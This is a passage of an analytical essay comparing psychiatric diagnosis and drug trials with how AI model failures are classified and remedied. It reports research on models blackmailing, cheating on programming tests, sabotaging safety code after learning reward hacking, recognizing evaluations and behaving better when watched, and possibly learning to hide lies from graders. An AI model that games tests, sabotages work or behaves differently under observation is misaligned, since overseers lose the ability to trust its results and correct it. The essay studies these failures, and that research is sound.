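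The second test used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt and was strongest when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Steering with "desperate" again led to more cheating, and steering with "calm" led to less. A behavioral manual would probably list blackmail and cheating on code separately, but these experiments suggest that they partly share a cause. In some cases, the "desperate" pattern increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed composed, so someone reading that reasoning would have missed the pattern's influence.

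Neither test shows that desperation is the whole explanation. Steering with moderate "anger" also increased blackmail, as did weakening the "nervous" pattern, so blackmail has several possible causes. The strength of a pattern also mattered. With very strong "anger", the model gave up its leverage by telling the whole company about the affair, which would probably get a different behavioral label. Because one cause can contribute to several behaviors, and each behavior has several causes, no simple list could match behaviors to causes one to one.

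### Rival explanations of the same behavior

A more basic objection is that researchers can often explain the same behavior in several ways, even when they can see inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large review of interpretability research, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. It also discusses the instability of the features that sparse autoencoders find. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points may find partly different features, and an autoencoder may split one concept into several features. The number of causes researchers count could therefore depend partly on the tool they use.

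Steering rules out some explanations, but its success doesn't show that a behavioral category has a single cause. Several teams had successfully steered "sycophancy" as a single behavior before Vennemeyer and colleagues. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction calculated from a mixture of behaviors overlaps with the direction for each of them, so steering with it can change them all at once. The "desperate" pattern could likewise combine one pattern for urgency that leads to cheating with another for threats that leads to blackmail.

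Simple algebra shows how hard it can be to count causes. Suppose a model's tendency to cheat depends on two internal signals, urgency (u) and threat (t):

tendency to cheat = u + t

One team concludes that cheating has two causes. Another team describes the same activity using "pressure" (p = u + t) and "balance" (b = u − t). Its formula is simply:

tendency to cheat = p

This team concludes that cheating has one cause. Neither team has lost any information, because anyone can recover the original signals from u = (p + b)/2 and t = (p − b)/2. The teams will also agree about the result of every steering experiment on cheating. Craver's argument that people must partly choose whether two mechanisms count as the same therefore applies to AI models too.

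But the choice need not be arbitrary. If urgency alone makes the model skip safety checks and threat alone makes it hide its mistakes, the first team can explain each behavior with one signal, while the second has to combine pressure and balance each time. The first description is then simpler and probably more useful. To find this out, researchers have to look at behavior beyond the kind they first set out to explain.

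### A test that could decide

The best way to compare the two kinds of classification is to see which one better predicts behavior in new situations. A test could work like this:

1. Collect failures from many models, and record both the behavior and the internal activity in each case.
2. Have one team group the models by behavior and another group them by internal activity. Both must use the same number of groups, since a team with more groups could make finer predictions.
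3. Fix the groups, then put the models in new situations that neither team has seen.
4. Have each team predict how often each model will misbehave, using only its group.
5. Compare the errors, and check whether using both sets of groups improves the predictions.

Suppose the first situation is a quiz in which 100 models all agree with users' false claims about equally often, and the new situation is a request for feedback on a bad poem. The behavioral team can't tell the models apart, so it predicts that each will flatter the poet 40% of the time. The other team sees that half the models have a strong internal signal for praise, and predicts 70% for those and 10% for the rest. If the second team's predictions are exactly right, its average error is zero and the behavioral team's is 30 points.

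The behavioral team should be free to use labels as precise as its observations permit, because otherwise the test would show only that detailed information predicts behavior better than a crude label does. If the models had also praised some users during the quiz, for example, the team could have used that praise to divide the models into groups. The teams should also test models from different companies, because a feature that predicts behavior in one model may have no clear counterpart in another.

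The brain-scan study of psychosis made a related comparison, but it tested how well brain structure could distinguish each group of patients from healthy people, not how well the groups predicted behavior. The biotypes did only slightly better than the diagnoses. AI researchers could run a much larger comparison because they can test the same model in thousands of new situations. If groups based on a model's internals predicted its behavior no better than behavioral groups did, developers would have little reason to classify failures by them, since behavioral labels take less work to assign and outsiders can check them.

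## Whether knowing the mechanism leads to better remedies

Doctors classify disorders, and AI developers classify failures, so that they can remedy them. Groups based on mechanism would be of limited use if they predicted behavior well but didn't lead to better remedies.

General paresis supports both sides of this argument, because doctors found one treatment by observation and a safer one by knowing the cause. In 1917 the Austrian psychiatrist Julius Wagner-Jauregg infected patients with malaria, because he had noticed that some people with psychosis improved after a high fever. He then stopped the malaria with quinine. Many patients got better, though some died of the treatment. In the 1940s doctors switched to penicillin, which is far safer and kills the syphilis bacterium that causes the disease.

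Many of psychiatry's drugs came from observation too. Doctors discovered one of the first antidepressants, iproniazid, when they gave it to people with tuberculosis and noticed that their mood improved. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade discovered that lithium treats mania in the 1940s, while testing a theory that a toxin in the body caused the condition. The theory was wrong, but lithium is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder.

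Psychiatric drugs often work across diagnoses. SSRIs, the most common antidepressants, help people with depression, anxiety disorders and OCD. This may be because these disorders share a mechanism, but a drug can also relieve a symptom that has many causes, as aspirin lowers a fever from malaria or flu. A drug's success is therefore weak evidence about the cause of an illness.

### A drug aimed at a brain circuit

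NIMH tried to work in the other direction, from mechanism to drug, when it launched the Fast-Fail program in 2012. *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2026) describes the program as an explicit application of RDoC's principles. Companies had often tested psychiatric drugs on hundreds of patients without knowing whether the drugs changed the brain as intended, so when a trial failed, nobody could tell whether the drug had missed its target or the target was wrong. Fast-Fail trials were small studies that checked the drug's effect on the brain first.

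One of them tested a theory about anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, and the brain's kappa-opioid receptors:

1. Stress releases dynorphin, a natural opioid that activates these receptors.
2. The active receptors reduce the release of dopamine in the ventral striatum, the region that responds to expected rewards.
3. The striatum then responds weakly, and the person stops looking forward to things.
4. A drug that blocks the receptors should restore the response, and the person's interest and pleasure with it.

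Most of the evidence for this chain came from animal studies. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* calls the kappa system's role in living people with depression "understudied".

Brain scans had shown that a tolerable dose of the drug, aticaprant, blocks nearly all the kappa receptors. In the FAST-MAS trial, researchers randomly assigned 89 people with anhedonia and a mood or anxiety disorder to take 10 milligrams a day or a placebo for eight weeks. Before and after treatment, the researchers scanned them as they did a task in which they could win or lose money.

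Morris and colleagues present the aticaprant trial as an example of treating a mechanism across diagnoses. The drug had its intended effect on the ventral striatum, whose average response to a possible win at the end of the trial was 0.72 in the aticaprant group and 0.33 in the placebo group, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations. Anhedonia also improved slightly more on aticaprant than on placebo, by 1.6 points on the Snaith-Hamilton scale, which runs from 14 to 56.

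The details were less encouraging. Both groups had started at about 0.63, so the response rose only a little on aticaprant and fell by about half on placebo. The researchers suggested that people respond less when they repeat the task, and that the drug had counteracted this. They may be right, but that would mean the drug prevented a decline over eight weeks, not that it repaired a weak response.

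The link between the scan and the symptom was also weak. Changes in the brain response and changes in anhedonia had a correlation of 0.2, so each accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Aticaprant also increased the striatum's response to a possible loss more than its response to a possible win. The scan may therefore have measured how much people cared about the outcome, whether good or bad. Overall depression scores were nearly the same in both groups.

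### Larger trials of two drugs

The drug's maker next tested aticaprant in people whose depression had not improved enough on an ordinary antidepressant. Participants kept taking the antidepressant and added either aticaprant or a placebo. *Efficacy and safety of aticaprant, a kappa receptor antagonist* (Schmidt, Kezic and colleagues, 2024) reports that aticaprant reduced depression scores by 2.1 points more than placebo on the MADRS, a scale from 0 to 60.

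The researchers had set a lenient threshold for success, which a useless drug would pass one time in five. The main result would have missed the usual threshold. The main analysis left out patients who had already improved on a placebo before the real treatment began. When the researchers included them, the drug's advantage rose to 3.1 points and would have met the usual threshold. As the theory predicts, the advantage in the main analysis was larger for patients with more severe anhedonia (3.2 points) than for the rest (0.6 points), but each group had only about 60 people.

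The larger trials that followed did not confirm the benefit. The table shows the average improvement on the MADRS after six weeks.

| Trial | Patients | Improvement on the drug | Improvement on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aticaprant, first depression trial | 121 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Aticaprant, VENTURA-1 | 313 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| Navacaprant, KOASTAL-1 | 383 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Navacaprant, KOASTAL-2 | 430 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
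| Navacaprant, KOASTAL-3 | 422 | 10.1 | 10.8 |

The VENTURA-1 figures come from the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Randomized, Double-blind, Multicenter, Parallel-group, Placebo-controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* (2025). Everyone in the main analysis had moderate to severe anhedonia as well as depression. The plausible range for the drug's effect was from 3.2 points better than placebo to 1.5 points worse. Johnson & Johnson (2025) ended the program that March, citing "insufficient efficacy in the target patient population".

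Navacaprant blocks the same receptors, and patients in its trials took it without another antidepressant. Psychiatric Times (2025) reported that one of these trials, KOASTAL-1, had failed. The drug's maker, Neumora (2026), then announced that KOASTAL-2 and KOASTAL-3 had failed too, and stopped developing the drug. The company had changed how it ran these two trials in early 2025, but among the 426 patients who enrolled after the changes, those on navacaprant and those on placebo both improved by an average of 12.1 points.

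### Was the theory wrong, or the trials?

Magaraggia and colleagues argue that the companies abandoned RDoC's principles after the early trials. FAST-MAS recruited people with anhedonia across diagnoses and measured their brains, whereas the large trials recruited people with a DSM diagnosis of depression and judged the drugs mainly by total depression scores. The companies had a practical reason, since regulators approve drugs for recognized conditions, and anhedonia across several disorders is not one.

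The choice of measure could have hidden a real benefit. A drug that restored pleasure but did nothing for sleep, appetite or guilt would change a total depression score only slightly. *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment* reports that most depression trials treat anhedonia as a secondary outcome and often measure it crudely.

But VENTURA-1 did select patients for anhedonia and measure it, with a 17-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. Scores improved by 12.0 points on aticaprant and 10.5 on placebo. The register gives no statistical test, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could easily produce a gap this small. In KOASTAL-1, only women's anhedonia improved significantly more on navacaprant than on placebo. KOASTAL-2 and KOASTAL-3, whose results came out after Magaraggia and colleagues published their argument, failed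 on both depression and their key secondary measures.

A better defense of the theory is that no trial selected patients by the mechanism. The FAST-MAS researchers originally wanted to recruit people with a weak striatal response, but decided they knew too little about how well the scan measured it. They recruited by symptom instead, as did the VENTURA-1 researchers. If anhedonia has several causes, many of the patients may have had nothing wrong with their kappa system.

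Suppose the receptors cause the loss of pleasure in one patient in five, and blocking them improves those patients' depression scores by 5 points more than placebo. The average benefit across all patients would be 1 point, close to what VENTURA-1 found, and a trial of that size would usually miss it. But a useless drug could easily produce the same result. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need a reliable way to identify the patients whose loss of pleasure the receptors cause, and they don't have one.

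Results with ezogabine, a former epilepsy drug, raise doubts about the scan. In a five-week trial with 45 depressed people who had high levels of anhedonia, ezogabine did not significantly increase the striatum's response to expected rewards, the trial's main goal. Yet depression and anhedonia improved more on ezogabine than on placebo. The Fast-Fail rules require the intended brain effect before a larger trial, even if symptoms improve, so aticaprant would have passed and ezogabine would have failed. The ezogabine trial was small and its benefit may not be replicated in a larger one, but a test of mechanism can reject a useful drug if it measures the wrong thing.

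The Fast-Fail approach made the failure more informative. Because aticaprant blocks the receptors and changes the striatum's response, the company can't blame a dose that was too low. Most likely, this change in the brain does little for most people with depression. According to Magaraggia and colleagues, as of March 2026 regulators had approved no treatment developed explicitly on RDoC's principles.

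### Choosing a drug by a biological marker

Knowing the mechanism could also help doctors choose among existing drugs. The APA's biomarker report in *The Future of DSM* (Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues, 2026) covers candidates for the biology domain of the planned manual. Three of the best known are psychosis biotypes, C-reactive protein and a "cognitive biotype" of depression.

A marker helps a doctor choose a drug only if it shows which drug will work better for the patient. Some markers show only that a patient is likely to do badly on every drug, which may be worth knowing but doesn't help with the choice. The most convincing test is a trial in which researchers measure the marker first, use it to assign treatment, and compare the results with those of ordinary prescribing. Most of the evidence, however, comes from researchers who looked for a link between marker and outcome after patients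 had been treated.

The psychosis biotypes, which B-SNIP derived from cognitive tests and brain recordings, may help doctors decide who should take clozapine. Clozapine often works when other antipsychotics have failed, but doctors usually keep it in reserve because it can dangerously lower white blood cell counts. Magaraggia and colleagues report preliminary data in which patients with one biotype responded especially well to it. Researchers found this link retrospectively, and it could be misleading, because people who take clozapine tend to have illnesses that resisted other drugs, and clozapine itself alters the brain's electrical activity. A multicenter trial is now testing the link prospectively. Carol Tamminga, who co-authored both the biomarker report and the B-SNIP studies, has a stake in the biotypes, which is another reason to wait for that trial.

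The liver releases C-reactive protein (CRP) during inflammation, and a cheap blood test can measure it. Uher and colleagues (2014) measured it in 241 people with depression who had taken either escitalopram, an SSRI, or nortriptyline, an older antidepressant. Escitalopram did better by about 3 points on the MADRS among patients with low CRP, while nortriptyline did better by about the same amount among those with higher CRP.

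This result could guide treatment because the better drug depends on the marker. If half of all patients have higher CRP, choosing the drug by CRP would improve patients' scores by an average of 1.5 points more than giving everyone escitalopram. But the researchers found the pattern afterward and had not used CRP to choose anyone's drug. Obesity and infections also raise CRP, so a high level doesn't show that inflammation is causing the depression. A marker can still guide treatment without being a cause, as the pattern of a fever once guided the use of cinchona bark.

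People with the cognitive biotype of depression do poorly on tests of attention, memory and self-control. Hack and colleagues (2023) found this biotype in 27% of 1,008 patients in a trial of three common antidepressants, which were assigned at random, not by biotype. About 39% of the patients with the biotype recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. The result suggests that these patients need a different treatment, but it doesn't show which one.

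Later studies selected patients by cognitive or brain measures before treating them, with mixed results. Magaraggia and colleagues cite the BIG-Depression study, which grouped patients by brain networks involved in planning and self-control and reported selective benefits from a drug that acts on alpha-2A receptors. They regard such results as proof of concept. They also describe ALTO-100, a depression drug that had looked promising in patients with a particular cognitive profile. Its developers ran a larger trial in patients chosen by such a marker, and the drug missed the trial's main goal.

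The ALTO-100 result is a reason for caution about the other two markers. Researchers who search old data for a group that responded well will usually find one, because they can divide patients in many ways and some groups will do well by chance. Of the three candidates, CRP has the most useful pattern and would be the easiest to test, but none is ready to guide prescribing.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

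AI developers also treat problems before they understand them. OpenAI stopped GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version, without first showing which change had caused the flattery. But developers can't always go back to an earlier model, and when they can't, they usually train the current one further.

The most direct remedy is to train the model on examples of good behavior in the situations where it went wrong. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this with older Claude models that had misbehaved in a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training on similar cases raised the models' scores on that test but did not improve their results in separate audits.

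Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked better. The model's own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

Perhaps the first method taught the model to recognize a type of test, while the advice taught it reasons it could apply elsewhere. If so, the advice came closer to the cause of the problem. But the advice may also have worked because it was more varied, and test scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Anthropic could still choose the better method, because it had checked the models in situations unlike the training examples.

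Success of this kind may be unusual. In a December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is an expert's judgment, not a measurement, and his team works on the main alternative to judging models by behavior. But his judgment fits the results of training on cases that resemble the test.

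### When cheating spreads

A remedy can also look successful because nobody has tested the model in the situations where the problem remains. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied reward hacking, which is specification gaming by a model during training. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training on which those cheats worked. One cheat was to end a program early with a signal that means success, so the tests appeared to pass.

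The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

They compared several remedies:

- **Ordinary post-training on chat conversations.** The model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.
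- **More varied post-training.** Adding a wider range of situations was effective.
- **Preventing the cheating.** If the model never learned to cheat, the other misbehavior did not appear.
- **Permission to cheat.** The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method they call inoculation prompting. It still cheated almost every time, but the other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

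The last result is hard to understand without the mechanism. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the model had learned from ordinary text that cheating goes with other kinds of bad conduct, so learning to cheat made it behave worse in general. When the model had permission to cheat, cheating no longer implied bad character, so the other bad conduct did not follow.

A developer who classified this failure by behavior would call it reward hacking and reject inoculation because the model kept cheating. If the developer considered the cause instead, they would see that inoculation had stopped the cheating from leading to much more dangerous behavior, though the cheating would still need its own remedy.

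The researchers tested this hypothesis about mechanism without looking inside the network. They changed an instruction, retrained the model and compared what it did. As in Jeong's cooperation game, a controlled experiment on behavior was enough to identify a cause that a developer could act on.

### What a view inside the model adds

A remedy can work without drawing on what researchers know about the internal cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that weakening the "toxic persona" feature made misaligned copies of GPT-4o behave better. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples, which requires no knowledge of the feature, restored good behavior.

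Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, made more direct use of a model's internals. They studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. For each trait, they instructed a model to show it in some answers and avoid it in others, then calculated a direction from the two sets of answers, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for agreement and praise. They then used the directions in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

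Training on bad data, such as wrong answers to math problems, could strengthen these traits. The researchers could weaken a trait afterward by subtracting its direction while the model was answering, but this tended to make the model generally less capable. Adding the trait's direction during training worked better. Fitting the bad data then required less change to the network itself, and when the researchers removed the added direction, the model showed less of the trait and kept more of its ability.

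Inoculation prompting works in a similar way. Both methods supply the bad trait from outside during training so that the model doesn't have to learn it, but inoculation prompting uses a sentence instead of a calculated pattern of activity. A sentence is much easier to produce, so developers have a reason to prefer the internal method only if it works better or in more situations. The two studies can't settle whether it does, because they used different models and different failures.

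| Remedy | Result | Did it require access to the network's activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cases like the test | Better scores on the test but not in separate audits | No |
| Training on advice about ethical dilemmas | Misbehavior on the test fell to about zero | No |
| Post-training on chats alone | Good behavior in chats but not in agent tasks | No |
| Permission to cheat during training | Other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%, but cheating continued | No |
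| Adding a bad direction during training | Weaker bad traits with less loss of ability | Yes |

Most of the successful remedies therefore came from better experiments on behavior. They worked because researchers thought about what the model was learning from its training and then tested the model in unfamiliar situations. Even persona vectors begin with a behavioral label, since someone has to decide which answers count as sycophantic before calculating a direction.

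The best argument for looking inside a model is that it can reveal a problem before there is any behavior to test. Chen and colleagues measured how far each set of training data would push a model along a direction associated with a bad trait, and could predict before training which sets would strengthen that trait. Their method also flagged some harmful examples that a language model had missed when it screened the text.

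## How far the comparison between patients and AI models holds

Chen and colleagues could predict which training data would cause trouble because they had both the data and the network. No psychiatrist has comparable access to a patient. Patients and models also differ in several other ways, and the differences don't all favor the same kind of classification.

### What researchers can do to a model

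Anyone who has a model's files can read and change its internal activity, as in the steering experiments. They can also copy the model, which may matter more. A psychiatrist can't treat and not treat the same person at once, so drug trials compare groups of different people, and the differences between people obscure the drug's effect. If depression scores typically vary by 10 points between patients, a trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point benefit. An engineer can alter one of two identical copies of a model and then ask both the same question. If the engineer also turns off the randomness in how the model picks its words, any difference between the answers must come from the alteration.

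Developers also know part of a model's history, and they can retrain the model with one thing changed, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did when they gave a model permission to cheat. A psychiatrist can ask about a patient's childhood but can't repeat it with a trauma removed.

All this favors classifying by mechanism, at least for people with the necessary access and money. Outsiders can run such experiments only on models whose files are public, and retraining a large model to test one suspected cause is very expensive.

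A drawback of copying is that a thousand conversations with copies of one model are like a thousand appointments with one patient. They show very precisely what that model does, but very little about other models.

### How long a finding lasts

Human brains change little from one generation to the next, so a good finding about the ventral striatum should still hold in thirty years. But developers replace AI models within months. The direction for sycophancy is a list of numbers specific to one network, so researchers have to find it again in a differently trained network, though they can keep the label "sycophancy".

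But behavioral findings can go out of date just as fast. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment built to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line had reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Four days before the new model came out, peralice had written that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested. The new result is tentative, since it comes from one environment and a couple of days' work.

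Some findings about a model's internals still hold after further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the features researchers find in a network before post-training usually still work afterward. A method can also work across models even when the numbers differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied one simple technique to the internal activity of six models. In each model, the technique distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts better than chance.

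Causes that lie in training probably persist longest across models, because developers tend to train each new model in roughly the same way as the last. If giving one model permission to cheat limits the damage from reward hacking, it's worth trying with the next. But an incident database whose entries must stay comparable for ten years should still use behavioral labels, since nobody knows what networks will look like by then.

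### Removing a symptom and leaving its cause

Post-training changes a network according to what the model does during training. Suppose a developer penalizes every lie that a grader catches. A model that becomes honest will get a perfect score, and so will a model that lies only when the grader can't catch it. The developer can't tell from the scores which of the two the training has produced.

Training an AI model against visible lies is similar to treating malaria with aspirin, which lowers the fever and leaves the parasite. But aspirin doesn't make the parasite harder to find under a microscope, whereas the training could make the remaining lies harder to detect.

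There is some evidence that models behave well partly because they treat the situation as a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment from work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research on ways to stop models from acting covertly. Covert behavior increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about whether they were being tested, and decreased when the researchers introduced such reasoning.

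Marks and colleagues expect a related problem when developers train a model to say something untrue. Suppose a company wants its model to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the model to say either that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't reveal them. The first answer is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training the model to give this answer would make it more willing to lie in general. They also think a model trained to deny having emotions might end up playing a character who has them and hides them. Both predictions come from their theory, and they don't report an experiment that tests either one.

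Psychiatrists face a milder version of this problem, since a patient who wants to leave the hospital may stop mentioning that they hear voices. In both cases the absence of a symptom is weak evidence of a cure, so it would be valuable to be able to check the cause directly.

### Models that recognize tests

Much of what researchers know about AI misbehavior comes from staged tests, and models increasingly recognize them. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A researcher who discarded every test in which the model mentioned being tested would therefore keep most of the tests it recognized.

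A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

measured rate = share of tests recognized × misbehavior when recognized + share not recognized × misbehavior in real use

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real situations of a certain kind, recognizes 80% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. The measured rate of misbehavior will be 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 20% = 4%, a fifth of the true rate. Tests can also overstate the rate. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a test because its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

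Researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies as reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether 25 models comply with requests at different rates when they think they are being observed, and found a gap of more than 1% in only five. Knecht and colleagues found that statements by models about being tested had little effect on the models' behavior.

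*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) may explain the conflicting results. The OpenAI study compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed its success rate in opposite directions. The line that peralice added to the prompt also told the model what the benchmark measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that information rather than to being told it was a test.

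Test recognition may also be too broad a category, as sycophancy turned out to be. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found at least three weakly related traits. Only one of the 15 correlations between its measures was statistically significant. A company that reports low "evaluation awareness" should therefore say which measure it used.

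Overseers have other problems besides test recognition. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported on how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make such detection possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

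The best argument for classifying AI failures by mechanism is probably that models can recognize tests and behave differently during them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", although it proposes such an instrument itself. It cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had created the difference themselves, but internal evidence has also helped with a problem that nobody created on purpose. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, interpretability research showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was recognizing tests and adjusting its behavior without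 any sign of this in its written reasoning.

Test recognition weakens the evidence from tests, but some evidence about behavior comes from other sources. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, which became apparent in ordinary use. The company now combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits that deliberately look for problems, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026). Test recognition would affect a behavioral classification much less if it were built from reports of real incidents rather than from staged tests.

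### Labels that change what they describe

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people differs from classifying things, because people can respond to the label. They may see themselves differently and change their behavior, and experts may then have to revise the description. He called this a looping effect.

Multiple personality was one of Hacking's main examples. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and some of the cases became famous. More and more unhappy people then developed the symptoms. By his account, early patients typically had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17. He didn't think the patients were faking. The diagnosis had given them a way to express their distress, and their symptoms then changed what doctors expected of the next patient.

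Unlike a patient, a model doesn't think over its diagnosis afterward, but developers train later models on what people write about AI misbehavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text affects the models trained on it. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the material about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the training data and showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

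The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The extra documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training data | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
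|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models. But the documents about bad behavior had only a small effect, which didn't extend to the second set of questions. The examples of good behavior had a much larger effect on both sets.

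Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model with the bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, the harm persisted through post-training.

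The experiment has important limits. Its models were far less capable than the leading ones, each question offered only two answers, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. They also found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

This differs from Hacking's loop because the label affects a later model, not the one it described. A manual of AI disorders would also add very little text compared with this experiment, which used an average of nearly 2,800 documents for each question they covered. One manual is therefore unlikely to create the disorders it lists, although thousands of articles about it might have some effect.

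A looping effect would probably be a greater problem for behavioral labels, because a model can imitate a vivid description of blackmail but not a list of numbers from inside a network. People who write case reports can reduce the risk with little effort by also describing what the model should have done. Many of the good examples in the experiment showed an AI that considered a bad action and rejected it, and Mui and colleagues already ask for the safe answer in their hospital scheme.

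### What counts as a disorder in a machine?

Jerome Wakefield, who argued that a mind can malfunction in a healthy brain, defines a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction". Something in the person must fail to do what evolution selected it to do, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of their society. Grief is painful but usually isn't a disorder, because people evolved to grieve. A failure that does no harm isn't a disorder either. Wakefield thinks RDoC needs a definition of this kind. "Slapping down criteria based on circuit activation does not make something a disorder," he says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Defining Dysfunction*.

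Evolution didn't produce language models, so anyone who applies this definition to them needs a substitute for evolution. Two candidates, training and the designer's intent, lead to different conclusions about what counts as broken. Training is closer to evolution because it also keeps whatever succeeds. The designer's intent is the more obvious choice, since people usually call a machine broken when it doesn't do what its maker meant it to do.

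| Case | Does the behavior earn what training rewarded? | Did the designers intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| A boat circles forever to collect points | Yes | No |
| A program runs past the coin it should collect | No | No |
| A chatbot built to defraud people succeeds | Yes | Yes |

If training sets the standard for dysfunction, neither the boat nor a model that flatters users because they reward flattery is dysfunctional. That seems wrong for a classification of failures, because it would leave out some of the most important ones. The designer's intent is the better standard because both cases depart from it.

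Designers' intent is also an imperfect standard for identifying AI failures. A company may want its model to please users and tell them the truth without having decided which matters more. A chatbot built to commit fraud does what its designers wanted, so it would be odd to call it disordered, but a regulator still needs a way to record it. Wakefield's test of harm also needs changing, because he means harm to the person with the disorder, while an AI failure usually harms somebody else. It therefore makes sense to record harm and departure from intent separately.

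Behavior is often enough to judge both patients and AI models. If a company publishes how its model should act, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution, anyone can compare a conversation with the document. To choose a remedy, an engineer then needs to know the mechanism.

### The case that it is more than a metaphor

Marks and colleagues, all at Anthropic, give the strongest reason to take the comparison with people seriously. According to their persona selection model, a network that learns to predict text must learn to simulate the people and characters who appear in it. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, it has to represent what each rival wants. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. If this is right, we can predict what an AI model will do from a psychological description of the Assistant, even though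 the network itself is nothing like a person.

The theory explains emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting much as MacDiarmid and colleagues do, holding that bad conduct makes the Assistant a worse character unless the prompt permits it. The theory also fits some odd behavior. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal for dangerous AIs in thought experiments. It's hard to see how post-training could have rewarded either answer.

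Evidence from inside the model also supports the theory. When researchers strengthen features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in ordinary human text, the Assistant shows the same trait. Marks and colleagues caution that features learned in initial training may be easier to interpret than those learned later, so researchers may mostly be finding evidence that favors the theory.

Other failures don't look human. Models with advanced mathematical ability have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with a harmful request. Marks and colleagues explain these as limits or bugs in the network that distort its portrayal of the Assistant character. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because they can attribute humanlike failures to the character and all the others to the network.

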